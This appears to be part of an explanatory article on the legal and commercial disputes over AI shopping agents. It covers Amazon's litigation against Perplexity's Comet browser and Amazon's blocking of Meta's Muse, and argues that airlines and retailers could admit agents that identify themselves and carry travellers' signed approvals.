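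Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then took up the suggestion in Smith's footnote. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company filed an amended complaint based on contract law on 21 September. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. If the disputed statement concerns how Comet reaches Amazon's site, it could matter a good deal, because Smith limited his decision to the facts before him. The dispute is now back with the lower court.

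The evening before, Amazon had blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, telling users that an unauthorised AI agent violated the conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse uses passwords and payment methods from secure storage without being able to see them.

Contract terms are a more natural basis for refusal than hacking law, and airlines have used them. In 2021 Southwest obtained a court order that stopped the travel site Kiwi.com from selling Southwest tickets in breach of the airline's website terms. A company can also enforce its terms without a court by closing an account or cancelling an order. But Perplexity may not be bound by a contract that only the shopper accepted, so it is easier to enforce the terms against the shopper.

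### Security, advertising and the right to an assistant

Amazon says that agents should "operate openly" and respect a company's decision on whether to take part. It compares them to online travel agencies, which sell an airline's tickets with its agreement. That comparison is fair for a company that sells tickets in its own name, but less convincing for a browser that customers use in their own accounts. Perplexity instead compares its Comet browser to an employee, and accuses Amazon of not believing in people's "right to hire labor", as Customer Experience Dive reports.

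Perplexity also says that Amazon wants to keep showing people advertisements and sponsored results, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2025). An agent looking for the cheapest suitable product may ignore them. Amazon also has competing products. PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* describes Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, and a test of "Buy For Me", which buys things for Amazon's customers from other companies' websites. Because Amazon sends its own software to shop elsewhere, it is poorly placed to object to shopping agents in general. But Perplexity's motives are no purer, since it gains users if Comet can shop everywhere and would not have to handle most of the complaints when an order goes wrong.

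The companies' strongest argument is that agents should identify themselves. An airline that can recognise an agent can slow down excessive searches, keep it away from check-in and require the traveller's approval before a sale. But identification also makes agents easy to block, so there is little reason to label them unless the company promises to admit agents that meet published conditions. United could, for example, accept an agent that has its own key, can't check anyone in, and presents the traveller's signed approval for each purchase.

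A rule-based core on the traveller's side doesn't achieve this alone, because the airline can't see it. Even if Perplexity put a perfect gate around Comet, Amazon would see only clicks. The airline needs either something it can verify, such as a signature, or to enforce the limits in its own system.

For now, the traveller carries most of the risk. Suppose a traveller approves every detail of a United ticket and their assistant then buys it. On Smith's reasoning, the traveller entered United's website using the assistant as a tool, so probably no one broke the hacking law, at least in the western states his court covers. But by the same reasoning, it was the traveller who broke United's terms. If United cancels the ticket the day before departure, the traveller may get the fare back but still have to pay several times as much for another seat.
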